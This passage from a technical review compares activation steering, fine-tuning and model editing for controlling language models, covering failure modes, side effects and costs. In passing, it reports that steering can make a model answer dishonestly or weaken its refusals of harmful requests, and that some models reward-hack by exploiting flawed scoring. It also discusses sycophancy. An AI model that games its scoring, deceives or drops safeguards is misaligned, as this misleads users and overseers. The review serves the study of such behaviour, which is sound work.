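The constant L sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The matrix M sets how much each direction counts towards the distance, and at the start all directions count equally. After fitting the classifier, the program computes the classifier's gradient at every training activation, which gives the direction in which the prediction changes fastest. It then replaces M with the average of the gradients' outer products and fits the classifier again. After several rounds, the concept vector is the top eigenvector of M, the direction to which the predictions are most sensitive.

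Suppose three training activations have gradients (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). The new M has 0.67 and 0.08 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and its top eigenvector is (1, 0). In the next round, a difference of 1 in the first number counts as 0.82, and the same difference in the second counts as 0.29. The classifier is therefore more sensitive to differences along the direction that mattered more before. An eigenvector's sign is arbitrary, so the program must also check which way to move along it to strengthen the concept. *Efficient and accurate steering of Large Language Models through attention-guided feature learning* uses correlation to do this.

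To steer the model, the program adds a multiple of each layer's concept vector to the activations of every token at that layer. Beaglehole and colleagues also combine concepts by adding their vectors, for example to make Llama-3.1-8B answer dishonestly in Shakespearean English. They report that earlier contrastive methods could not steer models toward some of the concepts they tried.

The same vectors can also detect a concept. Beaglehole and colleagues project the activations at all layers onto these vectors and train a final classifier on the projections. The table shows the classifier's accuracy at detecting hallucinations, or made-up content, with Llama-3.1-8B on two datasets.

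| Classifier | HaluEval | FAVA |
|---|---|---|
| RFM, all layers | 93.8% | 68.4% |
| Linear regression, all layers | 92.9% | 66.1% |
| Logistic regression, all layers | 93.5% | 61.4% |
| RFM, best single layer | 91.6% | 63.9% |
| Logistic regression, best single layer | 92.8% | 57.8% |

On HaluEval, the RFM was barely better than logistic regression. Its lead on FAVA was larger, but the margin of error there is about 3 to 4 points, so the advantage over linear regression could be chance. These results are clearer evidence for combining layers than for the nonlinear classifier. They also cover only detection, and a better detector doesn't necessarily give a better steering vector.

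UC San Diego's *A new method to steer AI output uncovers vulnerabilities and potential improvements* reports that newer and larger models were easier to steer. This is encouraging because the field has worked mostly with small models, although the researchers did not test closed commercial models. MIT News quotes a co-author, Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan, as saying that models contain concepts but that "they're not all actively exposed", which is also the premise of activation intervention.

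Larger models may also resist steering more often once it has taken effect. AE Studio's *Endogenous Steering Resistance* steered Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models towards topics unrelated to the question. Some models acknowledged the mistake partway through their answers and returned to the question while the steering continued, and the larger ones did so more often. AE Studio calls the evidence preliminary because it tested few models. The two findings are compatible, since a model can follow a steering vector at first and then correct itself, particularly if the vector is unrelated to the user's request.

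The method in *Science* adds its vectors whether or not the text needs correcting, so, like ActAdd and CAA, it can push harmless activations too far. The researchers list adapting it to specific inputs as a next step.

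## Where does activation intervention fail?

An activation intervention is easy to undo, but while it is on, it can make the model's text worse or change its behavior in unintended ways. Common tests do not always detect these problems.

### Too much strength

Nguyen and colleagues varied RADIANT's strength parameter Γ on Llama-7B and kept the probe weight w at 2.5. The scores are for TruthfulQA, and the last column gives the KL divergence from the original model.

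| Γ | True | Informative | True\*Info | MC2 | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 22.16% | 95.47% | 21.15% | 40.54% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 28.40% | 92.04% | 26.14% | 41.91% | 0.01 |
| 10 | 36.11% | 91.49% | 33.04% | 43.11% | 0.04 |
| 15 | 44.48% | 90.75% | 40.36% | 46.13% | 0.07 |
| 20 | 43.46% | 84.20% | 36.59% | 44.92% | 0.18 |

Each increase in Γ up to 15 made more answers true and slightly fewer informative. At 20, the model's predictions had moved more than twice as far from the original as at 15, yet its answers were no more truthful and fewer were informative. Nguyen and colleagues attribute this to unnatural sentences. That is plausible, but "No comment" is also uninformative, and they report no fluency scores for this sweep. They say they choose Γ on separate validation questions, but the scores at 15 are identical to those in their main results, so it is unclear which questions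 the sweep covers.

Macocco, Rodríguez and colleagues (2026), in *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning*, measured fluency directly. They applied CAA, ITI and AcT to three Qwen3 models (0.6, 8 and 14 billion parameters) and to SmolLM3-3B, trying to make each model write about one of 60 concepts, such as carrots, in response to prompts like "Tell a story". Another language model rated the continuations. In the base models, which have had no instruction training, the steering methods that successfully introduced the concept also made the text much less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. Much of the loss came from repetition. Under AcT, for example, SmolLM3-3B kept writing "If you are a carrot, then you are a carrot." CAA offered the best balance overall. Adding a concept probably causes more repetition than removing toxicity does, so detoxification may reduce fluency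 less.

In the instruction-tuned versions of the same models, the text stayed fluent, but steering made the models write about the target concept hardly more often than they did without intervention. It still reduced toxicity somewhat. Larger models were also harder to steer, whereas UC San Diego reports that larger models are easier to steer with Recursive Feature Machine vectors. Macocco and colleagues did not test those vectors, so the different methods may explain the conflicting results.

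Their results also cast doubt on perplexity, which many steering studies use as their only check on fluency. Across 48 combinations of model and method, perplexity had a rank correlation of 0 with the fluency ratings. A continuation that repeated "carrots are carrot" had a perplexity of 4.29, while the well-formed question "What is the sound of the carrot?" scored 50.31. Diversity, counted in single words, tracked the ratings much more closely, with a correlation of 0.81.

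*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026), which introduces a test suite for steering methods, reports that the intended effect and the side effects generally grow together as strength increases. Capping is one way to limit the damage. Like LiSeCo, it changes an activation only past a limit, here a threshold τ along an unwanted direction v of length 1:

h′ = h − max(0, vᵀh − τ) · v

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) applies capping to models that exploit flaws in how a task is scored. The developer still has to choose the threshold τ, and a stricter one has a stronger effect but changes more activations.

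### Gates that fire on the wrong text

At RADIANT's usual setting, w = 2.5, the average probe in Llama-7B misses 0% of the undesirable validation texts but flags 78% of the desirable ones. Even so, the method worked best at this setting. True\*Info rose from 24.39% at w = 1 to 40.36% at w = 2.5, then fell to 34.21% at w = 3.

Catching more false answers may explain part of this rise. But a larger w also moves the probe's boundary further into the desirable region, so RADIANT's map has to move activations further to cross it. This makes w partly a second strength setting, and the sweep cannot separate the two effects.

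The 78% is an average over single-head probes, whereas RADIANT's gate is a vote among the heads of one layer. Voting can make errors rarer or more common. Suppose 32 probes err independently and the gate needs 17 votes to flag a text. If each probe wrongly flags 32% of the desirable texts and misses 32% of the undesirable ones, the gate will wrongly flag about 1% and miss about 3%. If each probe wrongly flags 78% of the desirable texts, the gate will flag more than 99% of them, because most of the probes will misclassify most of those texts.

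Heads in the same layer process the same text and tend to make the same mistakes, so neither calculation gives RADIANT's actual rate. The chosen layer probably also has better probes than average. But the previous section's rough estimate that the gate flags at least two thirds of desirable texts did not assume that heads err independently. The edit's small effect (a KL divergence of only 0.07 at this setting) therefore probably protects true answers more than the gate does.

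The miss rate of 0% is also inexact. Elsewhere in the paper, Nguyen and colleagues give miss rates of 2.3% for Llama-7B and 5.4% for Llama-3-8B. With a more conventional loss, the probes missed 10.4% and 12.8%, and True\*Info was lower on Llama-7B (37.64% instead of 40.36%) but slightly higher on Llama-3-8B (38.36% instead of 37.78%). A developer can apparently miss a tenth of the bad answers without losing much, and so could use probes that intervene on fewer of the good ones.

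Gates that compare activations with a reference vector have a similar weakness. *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) added such a gate to five steering methods. The gate fired too often when the goal was to reduce bias, because the bias prompts resembled the everyday instructions used to calibrate it. But gated steering was usually the most effective setting for reducing made-up content, and it added only minor side effects. To keep the gate from firing too often, calibration texts should include harmless prompts on the same subjects as the unwanted ones.

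### Why steering at several layers misleads later probes

Shifting activations at one layer can make steering directions fit less well and probes less accurate at later layers.

A shift added at one layer can make a probe at a later layer misclassify text. The previous section's classifier has weights (1, −0.8). The wanted average (2, 1) scores 1.2 and the unwanted average (0, 1) scores −0.8, so the boundary is halfway between them, at 0.2. Suppose this classifier is used as a probe at layer 14, where a harmless text's activation is normally (1.8, 1). It scores 1.0, so the text passes. If the developer adds a shift at layer 10, the layers in between transform it, and it might reach layer 14 as (0.6, 2). The activation is then (2.4, 3), which scores 0, so the probe flags the harmless text. A shift in another direction could raise an unwanted text's score above the boundary, and the probe would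 miss it.

RADIANT avoids the problem by intervening at only one layer, because the activations of that layer's heads depend only on earlier layers, which RADIANT does not change. AcT addresses the same problem for maps at several layers by fitting them one layer at a time.

Nguyen and colleagues argue that shifted inputs weaken ITI, but they do not measure the effect. The closest evidence is their test of RADIANT's map on the heads that ITI selects, which are scattered across layers. True\*Info was only 3.7 points lower with these heads than with RADIANT's own. The two sets of heads differ in other ways too, so this gap only roughly indicates that the problem was modest in this case.

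### One vector, opposite effects

A vector that works on average can still have the opposite of the intended effect on a particular input. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) tested CAA on four chat models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and on seven behaviours, including hallucination and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. On new questions, steering moved the probability of the target answer by an average of 0.124 in the intended direction, almost the same as the 0.125 on the questions used to choose the settings. An average gain of this size doesn't show that steering helped on every question. A vector that raised the probability of the right answer by 0.3 on seven questions and lowered it by 0.3 on three would still have an average gain of 0.12.

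*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAA shifts behaviour in the wrong direction on many inputs. Raj also cites Tan and colleagues (2024) and *Steering Off Course* (2025) as evidence that steering's effects vary substantially across prompts, concepts and models. These findings qualify the favourable reliability rating that Ostermann and colleagues give difference-based steering, because its average effect over many inputs may be stable even when its effect on individual inputs is not.

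Azizi and colleagues look for the cause in curvature. Let L(v) be a loss that falls as the model behaves more as intended. For a small steering vector v,

L(v) ≈ L(0) + gᵀv + ½ vᵀHv

Here g is the slope, and H, called the steering Hessian, is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to v. A small step along a sharp direction, one with high curvature, can change the loss a great deal.

In an invented example, g = (−1, 0) and H is diagonal with entries 0.5 and 60. For the steering vector v = (1, 0.2), the slope term lowers the loss by 1, but the curvature term raises it by ½ × (0.5 × 1 + 60 × 0.04) = 1.45, so the loss rises by 0.45. Without its second component, the vector is (1, 0) and the loss falls by 0.75. The two vectors are nearly the same, with a cosine similarity of 0.98 and lengths that differ by about 2%.

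The measured vectors behaved much like this one. Azizi and colleagues removed the sharp component from steering vectors in 36 conditions. The cosine similarity between the old and new vectors stayed above 0.974, and for typical settings the length fell by less than 3%. But the curvature along the vector fell by a median factor of 4 and a maximum factor of 12. Steering along only the sharp directions reversed the intended behaviour in every condition, at rates of 53 to 100%.

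Removing sharp components changes the vector's size and direction only slightly, but it cannot prevent every reversal. If an input in the example has the slope (1, 0) instead of (−1, 0), even the flattened vector raises the loss. Developers therefore need to count the inputs on which a vector has the opposite of its intended effect, as well as average its effect across inputs.

### Side effects on other behaviour

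Siu and colleagues measured how steering one behaviour changes others in Gemma-2-2B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. They steered the models towards less bias and less made-up content, among other goals, and tested them on 18 datasets. Their measure of side effects, entanglement, is the root mean square change over all the datasets outside the target:

entanglement = √(average of (score after − score before)²)

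If steering raises one of four scores by 0.1, lowers another by 0.1 and leaves the other two unchanged, entanglement is about 0.07. The plain average of the changes would be 0 because they cancel. Entanglement counts improvements as well as damage, so readers also need the individual scores to tell the two apart.

Social behaviours, such as sycophancy and encouraging users to prolong a conversation, were the most vulnerable, with declines of up to 76%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by anywhere from 25% towards the right to 28% towards the left, depending on the model. When Siu and colleagues made Llama-3.1-8B less likely to contradict the text it was given, the model became far more biased and did worse on moral questions, even when the steering was gated. Gated steering that made Qwen-2.5-7B's answers about ambiguous scenes less stereotyped could make the model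 agree more often with openly toxic statements. The bias interventions closed less than 20% of the gap to a perfect score, possibly because the models already scored high.

Steering a model towards an unrelated goal can also weaken its refusals of harmful requests, as *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) reports.

Steering one behaviour can change another, but the similarity in direction between their steering vectors predicts these side effects poorly. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured the effects among 67 behaviours in three models, and similarity explained at most 23% of them. Some effects were asymmetric, with steering behaviour A strengthening B while steering B weakened A. Similarity cannot predict this asymmetry because A is as similar to B as B is to A. The paper presents another method that ranks an intervention's likely side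 effects and predicts the direction of each before anyone applies the intervention.

Raj reached a similar conclusion from 1,176 measurements. The similarity of two vectors had a correlation of only 0.29 with the effect of one vector on the behaviour the other targets, and 0.04 with the size of that effect regardless of direction. The effects were largest about 42% of the way through the model. CAA also worked best near that depth (35 to 52%) in the Llama and Mistral models, so moving the intervention to a layer with fewer side effects may weaken it.

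Limiting how much steering can change ordinary output reduces its side effects. Siu and colleagues normally rejected any combination of layer and strength that shifted next-token predictions on everyday instructions by a KL divergence of more than 0.1. Without this filter, steering reduced hallucination more effectively, but entanglement, the unintended change in other behaviours, often more than doubled. Adding a gate, which applies steering only to selected inputs, reduced entanglement again.

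### Several vectors at once

A developer may want a model to be polite, truthful and fair at the same time, and could add one vector for each. If the vectors overlap, they change each other's strength. For two vectors of length 1, with strengths α₁ and α₂ and an angle θ between them, the total push along the first is

α₁ + α₂ cos θ

If two steering vectors have a cosine of −0.3 and both are added at strength 2, the activation moves 1.4 along each vector instead of 2. The developer could raise both strengths to about 2.86 to compensate, but this would make the total change to the activation larger.

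Vectors at right angles do not weaken each other in this way, but adding several still produces a larger shift. Four of them, each at strength 2, move the activation by a distance of 4, twice as far as one alone. In Raj's experiments, larger shifts went with greater damage to the model's predictions of ordinary text (a correlation of 0.82), so vectors that are harmless individually could be too strong together.

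Correcting for overlap would not remove all interference either, because similarity predicts so few of the side effects. It is less clear how serious the problem is in practice. Siu and colleagues steered one behaviour at a time, and Ostermann and colleagues rate the evidence on combining steering methods as mixed or thin. A developer who combines vectors has to test the combination itself, since vectors that work well separately may not work well together.

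### Damage that multiple-choice tests miss

Most checks for lost abilities use multiple-choice questions, which need only one token or a comparison of fixed answers. A longer written answer can go wrong at any token. If steering added a 0.2% chance of a serious error at each token, it would spoil about 1 in 500 one-token answers but about a third of 200-token answers.

Raj's experiments show that multiple-choice benchmarks can miss the damage activation intervention does to a model's other abilities. For each of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction, Raj chose the strength with the largest effect among those that appeared to lower the score on each of three multiple-choice benchmarks, including MMLU, by no more than 3 percentage points. Raj then tested the same strength on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems for which the model writes out a solution. Accuracy fell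 by 10.24 points on average. The drop was statistically clear in only 14 of the 56 cases, but the test had just 64 questions, too few to detect moderate losses reliably. Perplexity on Wikipedia text also rose by 6.63% on average.

Siu and colleagues found that steering hardly changed reasoning, with entanglement below 2%. However, their main reasoning tests were multiple-choice, so the models might still have become worse at writing out a solution. *MetaSteer* (2026), which steers with a trained adapter, has the same limitation. Its six main models lost at most 0.37 points on TruthfulQA, but this was on the multiple-choice version.

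In another example, from RADIANT's sweep, MC2 at Γ = 20 was 44.92%, more than 4 points above the unmodified model's score, but the share of informative written answers had fallen by 11 points. A developer who checked only MC2 would have accepted this setting.

Multiple-choice tests can also mismeasure the intended effect. Raj had a language model rate written answers on a scale from 0 to 4. Steering against sycophancy lowered the average score from 2.29 to 1.35, and steering towards it raised the score to 2.77. For hallucination, steering in either direction raised the average score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Some answers from Llama 3.1 had not ended after 4,096 tokens, a failure that a multiple-choice test cannot detect. Raj did not check the ratings against human judgement.

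*What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) checked its judge models against people and found close agreement. It tested published CAA vectors on two models. The refusal vector had a large effect in the multiple-choice test but did not make written refusals more frequent. The sycophancy vector had no positive effect in the multiple-choice test but increased sycophancy in written answers. Steering increased hallucination in both tests, unlike in Raj's experiment. The two papers' results differ, so even a test of written answers may not show whether a vector works in another model or with other prompts.

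Fixing the layer and strength before a final test on new questions, as in Raj's procedure, may be a partial remedy. At the 3-point limit, 40 of the 55 selected interventions kept both their effect and the protected abilities on new questions. At a 1-point limit, the procedure selected no intervention in 32 of 56 cases, and only 9 of the other 24 interventions passed. Some of these failures may be due to the small samples, because a 1-point loss is hard to rule out with about 1,500 questions. The procedure protects only the abilities it measures, so a developer who wants good written answers has to measure them when choosing the strength.

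## What does each method need in data, memory and time?

Full fine-tuning takes about eight times as much memory as running the model. LoRA, model editing and activation intervention take only a little more than the model itself. These three differ mainly in the data they need, how much computation they add when the model runs, and how easily a developer can switch them off. The examples that follow use a model shaped like Llama-2-7B, with 32 layers, a residual stream of 4,096 numbers and about 7 billion weights.

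### Memory to make the change

Running this model takes 14 GB, because developers usually store each weight as a 16-bit number, which is 2 bytes. Training takes far more. Most developers use Adam, a form of gradient descent that keeps two running averages for every weight, and they mix 16-bit with 32-bit numbers. For each weight, the program then holds

2 (weight) + 2 (gradient) + 4 (more precise copy of the weight) + 4 + 4 (running averages) = 16 bytes

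or 112 GB in total. It also has to keep activations from the forward pass in order to compute the gradients. For 16 examples of 1,000 tokens each, these add about 4.2 GB if the program keeps only the residual stream entering each layer and recomputes the rest. They add many times more if it keeps everything.

Nguyen and colleagues used four NVIDIA RTX A5000 cards with 24 GB each, or 96 GB in total. This is less than 112 GB, which helps to explain why they fine-tuned only GPT-2 Large. That model has about 0.8 billion weights and needs only about 12 GB by the same calculation.

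LoRA would have fitted on one of those cards. A common choice is to adapt two attention matrices in each layer, the query matrix, which helps to select earlier tokens, and the value matrix, which determines what the head takes from them. At rank 8, this trains

2 × 32 × 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) ≈ 4.2 million

weights. Their gradients and averages take up less than 0.1 GB, so the total is about 18 GB with the activations from the 16 examples. QLoRA, a variant that stores the frozen weights in about 4 bits each, would cut the 14 GB to about 3.5 GB. The complaint that changing the weights takes substantial computing power is therefore fair to full fine-tuning but much less so to LoRA.

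An edit to one feed-forward output matrix changes up to 11,008 × 4,096 weights, or about 45 million, which is ten times as many as LoRA trains. ROME also needs the matrix C, which records how much the model uses each direction in key space. C has 11,008 rows and columns and takes up about 0.5 GB in 32-bit numbers. The developer computes it once for each layer and reuses it for later edits. MEMIT needs one for every layer it edits, or almost 3 GB for six layers.

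DINM has no such matrix, but it trains 45 million weights by gradient descent, which adds about 0.6 GB of memory with Adam. The weights it edits are in one of the last layers, so gradients pass back through only a few layers and DINM stores fewer activations than LoRA does.

Wang and colleagues found that editing Mistral-7B on two A800 cards used less memory than SFT or DPO, but their SFT baseline trained all the weights. Excluding activations, LoRA needs about 14.1 GB on the 7-billion-parameter model and the editing method DINM needs about 14.6 GB, so editing has no clear memory advantage over LoRA.

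Computing a steering vector requires no gradients, only running the model on the texts and recording activations, so 14 GB and a little working space are enough. Steering methods that train through the model, such as ReFT and LoFiT, need stored activations just as LoRA does. Steering with a sparse autoencoder can also require a lot of memory. An autoencoder that splits the residual stream into 65,536 features has about 537 million weights, and training it with Adam takes 8.6 GB in addition to the model. Ostermann and colleagues rate this kind of steering negatively for both computing and data, although a developer can avoid most of these demands if someone has already published an autoencoder for the model.

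### How many examples, and of what kind?

DINM needs only one example. For SFT and DPO, Wang and colleagues provided 4,050 training examples. These combine 270 harmful questions with 15 attack prompts, so they are less varied than 4,050 separate questions would be. Producing them took fairly little human work, because GPT-4 wrote the safe replies, an older OpenAI model wrote the unsafe ones, and people corrected the safe replies that a classifier flagged.

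Some methods that edit weights need more than one example. MEND, which Wang and colleagues used as a baseline, first trains a separate network to produce edits, and in their setup this takes a full training set and up to 30,000 steps. ROME needs only one new fact, but it also needs general text, which can be unlabeled, to estimate C. Its formula uses the inverse of C, which exists only if the text sample contains at least 11,008 different keys. Every token supplies a key, so this minimum is easy to reach, but a reliable estimate takes far more text.

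The amount of data steering needs varies widely. ActAdd uses one pair of prompts, and Beaglehole and colleagues found concept vectors with as few as 64 labelled prompts. More examples help because the noise in an average shrinks with the square root of their number. A single pair gets no benefit from averaging, but with 64 texts in each group, the standard error of each group's average is an eighth of the spread within the group.

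RADIANT uses much more data. Nguyen and colleagues split TruthfulQA into 5,918 question-answer pairs, each labelled true or false. They fit the intervention on 326 of the questions, or roughly 2,400 labelled answers, and tune it on another 82. A fixed vector could be fitted with less data, but RADIANT's map also depends on a covariance matrix, which describes how a head's 128 numbers vary together. Inverting this matrix without further tricks requires more than 128 flagged texts for every head. Activation intervention can therefore require about as many labels as a small fine-tuning project.

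The methods also need different kinds of data. SFT needs only good responses, while DPO, DINM, ActAdd and CAA need pairs of contrasting texts.

ITI, RADIANT, AcT and Recursive Feature Machines can work with two unpaired sets of text. To reduce toxicity, a developer could collect 500 comments with high Perspective scores and 500 with low ones. This is easier than writing pairs, but if the toxic comments are mostly about football and the others about cooking, the vector will partly represent the difference in topic. Gates may need a third set as a control.

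Labels for truthfulness take more work to produce than labels for toxicity. A classifier can sort comments by toxicity automatically, but someone who knows the facts has to judge whether an answer about arthritis is true.

### Time to prepare the change

DINM takes 10 gradient steps on its one example. Counting each step as one example processed, a single pass of SFT over the 4,050 examples processes 405 times as many, and SFT may need several passes. Computing a steering vector from the difference in means takes one forward pass per text and no backward pass, so the computation itself is quick.

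RADIANT takes longer. On an A5000 card, Nguyen and colleagues needed 15.64 seconds to train the probe for one layer of Llama-7B and 52.33 seconds to compute the map for one head. Around 50 of those 52.33 seconds went into solving an optimisation problem. Run one after another, training the probes for all 32 layers takes about 8 minutes and computing the maps for the 32 heads of one layer takes about 28. Each head's optimisation problem is independent of the others, so a developer could solve several at once. On Llama-3-8B, the times were about 10% longer.

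### The cost of searching and testing

Those 36 minutes cover one setting of RADIANT. For each model, Nguyen and colleagues tried four values of the probe weight w and five of the strength Γ, which makes 20 combinations. If a program ran everything in turn and reused nothing except the probes, the search would take about 10 hours on Llama-7B:

4 × 8.3 minutes + 20 × 27.9 minutes ≈ 9.9 hours

It would also have to generate 20 × 82 = 1,640 validation answers and have each one judged. The judges were fine-tuned GPT-3.5 models, so the test relied on fine-tuning, which the method itself avoids. A developer could skip most of the search by starting from the usual values, w = 2.5 and Γ = 15.

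Computing a plain steering vector takes less work than searching for the layer and strength at which to apply it. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) cites many studies that found the result highly sensitive to strength. A full grid of 32 layers and 5 strengths has 160 settings. If the developer tests each for toxicity with 100 prompts and 25 continuations of 20 tokens per prompt, the model has to generate 8 million tokens. If the 4,050 SFT examples averaged 500 tokens, one pass over them would cover about 2 million. Training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as running the model, so the search and the training pass would need similar amounts of computation.

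Fine-tuning also requires a search, over learning rates and numbers of passes through the data, and each trial is a new training run. Each steering trial takes less compute, but steering tends to need more trials. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* proposes predicting whether an intervention will succeed before the model finishes generating the text, which would let developers abandon poor settings early.

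Every method also needs testing, and building a test can take more labelling than changing the model. DINM edits a model with one example, but to judge the result, Wang and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,800 labelled replies. Two people labelled the replies, and a third settled disagreements.

### Time and memory while the model runs

Full fine-tuning, LoRA, ROME and MEMIT add nothing to the model's running time once the developer has merged their changes into the weights, because the matrices keep their size. DINM also changes the weights, but it is a partial exception because it appends an instruction of about 20 tokens to every query.

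Activation intervention slightly increases the time each answer takes. Nguyen and colleagues report the average increase for five models, three of which are below.

| Model | ITI | RADIANT | RADIANT, parallel version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B | 2.53% | 6.82% | 1.75% |
| Llama-7B | 2.46% | 3.09% | 1.45% |
| Llama2-chat-13B | 2.51% | 4.72% | 1.57% |

The added arithmetic is too small to explain these increases. RADIANT's maps for 32 heads take about half a million multiplications per token, less than 0.01% of the model's own 7 billion or so. The rest of the extra time probably comes from starting many small operations one after another. The parallel version handles all the heads of the layer together and removes about half of the extra time on Llama-7B. An intervention that makes answers longer or shorter would also change the time per answer, even if the time per token stayed the same.

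The overhead can be larger on software built for speed. In *EasySteer*, Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) added steering to vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving language models. They tested it with a 28-layer, 1.5-billion-parameter model on an A6000 graphics card. The vectors they added were all zeros, so that steering would not change the length of the answers. The table gives the speed in tokens per second.

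| Setting | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens | Many requests, up to 128 tokens | Many requests, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 67.76 | 67.84 | 10,248 | 7,563 |
| One layer | 60.61 | 58.61 | 9,194 | 7,244 |
| All layers | 53.33 | 56.84 | 8,991 | 7,074 |
| Three vectors in all layers | 44.42 | 52.27 | 8,307 | 6,854 |

Steering one layer slowed a single request by 11 to 14%. With many long requests at once, which is closer to how a busy service runs, the slowdown was only 4%. The model is small, so a fixed delay takes up a larger share of the running time than it would in a model with 7 billion parameters.

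Xu and colleagues also compared EasySteer with two older steering libraries. On many long requests, it was 10.8 times as fast as pyreft and 22.3 times as fast as repeng. Much of that gap must come from vLLM, since the older libraries run on slower general-purpose software. The comparison does not include the speed of an unsteered model on that software.

Zhengxuan Wu (2025) argues in *On representation steering* that researchers too readily call steering efficient without comparing it with a prompt. A prompt takes up memory because the model caches a key and a value for every token at every layer. Wu's estimates assume that each key and each value contains 64 numbers, but in a model like Llama-2-7B each contains 4,096, which adds up to about 0.5 MB per token across all layers. A 50-token instruction therefore takes up 26 MB, compared with 8 KB for a steering vector.

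Wu's conclusion still holds after the correction. The 26 MB is only about 1% of the cache for a conversation of 4,096 tokens, and attending to the instruction adds about 0.2% to the computation for each new token. Long prompts need much more memory. Nguyen and colleagues use a prompt with 50 worked examples as a baseline. If each example took 30 tokens, the prompt's cache would take up about 0.8 GB for each conversation, unless several conversations shared one copy.

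### Serving many behaviours at once

A company might want ten versions of the same model, for example a strict one for schools and a more permissive one for novelists. With full fine-tuning, ten versions take 140 GB. Ten LoRA additions take 84 MB, and the server can keep one copy of the base model and compute each addition separately for the requests that need it. Merging an addition into the weights removes the extra computation, but different versions can then no longer share one copy of the base model.

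ROME's rank-one change takes even less space, because it can be stored as 15,104 numbers, or about 30 KB. If it isn't merged into the model's weights, it works like a rank-1 LoRA addition. DINM's change is not guaranteed to be low-rank, so it is safest to store the whole matrix, which takes 90 MB. Ten steering vectors for one layer take about 80 KB, and RADIANT's maps and probes for one layer take about 1.1 MB.

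A server processes tokens from many requests in one batch, so to serve different vectors to different users, the software has to add each vector only to the tokens of the right request. With the plug-in described in *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026), each request can have its own steering method, strength, layers and vector. According to the paper, the standard version of vLLM does not let developers read or change a model's internal states.

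Activation steering can slow down text generation. Serving programs record a fixed sequence of operations for the graphics card and replay it for every token, and code that interrupts the sequence slows them down. Ko and colleagues build the steering step into the recorded sequence and describe the remaining overhead as small, but they advise developers to intervene in as few places as possible. For models too large for one card, *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models* (2026) describes steering across several cards without extra passes through the model.

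By 2026, steering was possible on fast serving software, but mostly through add-ons. Ostermann and colleagues write that current practice depends on custom code and manual tuning, and they call for libraries of tested vectors. EasySteer provides ready-made vectors for eight areas, including safety and truthfulness. A model with changed weights needs no add-ons or custom code, because it runs on any software that can run the original.

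### Switching off and undoing

A developer can switch steering off for one request by leaving out the vector, but switching it off in the middle of a conversation is harder. Steering at layer 10 changes the keys and values that the model caches at all later layers. If the developer removes the vector after the third reply, the model still uses the altered keys and values from the first three replies until the server recomputes them. For the same reason, steered and unsteered requests cannot share a cached prompt.

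A change merged into the weights affects every request. To exempt one, the server needs a second copy of whatever changed, which takes 90 MB for an edited matrix and 14 GB for a fully fine-tuned model. Ko and colleagues argue that taking a model out of service to retrain it would disrupt the people who depend on it, and that providers need a way to patch it while it runs. A provider with spare memory can avoid most of the disruption by starting the new version alongside the old one and then redirecting requests.

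Anyone who kept the original weights can easily undo a single weight change, but undoing one of many edits is harder because each edit starts from the matrix that the earlier ones produced. Subtracting the fifth of twenty edits, for example, leaves fifteen later ones that were computed for a different matrix. It is cleaner to restore the original weights and repeat the other nineteen edits. With ROME or MEMIT, that requires a record of every edit.

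### Who has the necessary access?

Model editing and activation intervention require the model's weights, or at least software that exposes its internals. Anyone with a suitable graphics card can use these methods on an open model. With a closed model, usually only the company behind it can use them.

Fine-tuning is sometimes possible without access to the weights. Qi and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, and Betley and colleagues GPT-4o, through a service in which the customer uploads examples and the provider does the training. The customer doesn't need the 112 GB of memory, because the training runs on the provider's machines, but cannot choose which matrices change or inspect the resulting weights. The provider also decides which models to offer and which data to accept. Someone who can only send text to a model can only use prompting.

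The following table gives the figures for the 7-billion-parameter model. The figures for steering's overhead at inference come from other models, EasySteer's 1.5-billion-parameter model for the single vector and Llama-7B for RADIANT.

| Method | Stored for each behaviour | Memory to make the change | Data | Running cost | Can one request do without it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt of 50 tokens | The text; 26 MB of cache in use | None | None | About 0.2% more computation | Yes |
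| Full fine-tuning | 14 GB | 112 GB plus activations | Often thousands of responses | None | Only with a second model |
| LoRA, rank 8 | 8.4 MB | 14.1 GB plus activations | Often thousands of responses | None if merged | If not merged |
| ROME, one fact | 30 KB | 14.5 GB plus some activations | One fact and unlabelled text | None if merged | If not merged |
| DINM | 90 MB | 14.6 GB plus some activations | One request with two replies, one ordinary question | An instruction of about 20 tokens | Only with a second copy of the matrix |
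| Steering vector, one layer | 8 KB | 14 GB | One pair to hundreds of texts | 4 to 14% lower speed | Yes |
| RADIANT | 1.1 MB | 14 GB plus recorded activations | About 2,400 labelled answers | 1.45 to 3.09% more time | Yes |

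## Which method reduces toxic and biased output most?

In the most direct comparison so far, fine-tuning reduced toxicity more than activation intervention on difficult prompts, while the two were close on milder ones. That comparison and others like it leave out model editing. They also focus mainly on toxicity, so there is much less evidence on fairness.

### Ten methods on GPT-2 Large

Nguyen and colleagues compare RADIANT with nine other methods on GPT-2 Large, a model from 2019. They fitted RADIANT to online comments that people had labelled as toxic or non-toxic. The test uses 25 continuations, each up to 20 tokens long, for each of the non-toxic prompts from *RealToxicityPrompts*. Perspective scores their toxicity, and a larger model, GPT-2 XL, measures their perplexity. The diversity figures are based on single words.

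| Method | How it works | Expected maximum toxicity | Toxicity probability | Perplexity | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | | 0.39 | 0.25 | 24.66 | 0.58 |
| DAPT | Further training on non-toxic text | 0.27 | 0.09 | 30.27 | 0.57 |
| PPLM | Gradient steps during generation | 0.38 | 0.24 | 32.58 | 0.58 |
| GeDi | Reweights next-token probabilities | 0.24 | 0.06 | 48.12 | 0.62 |
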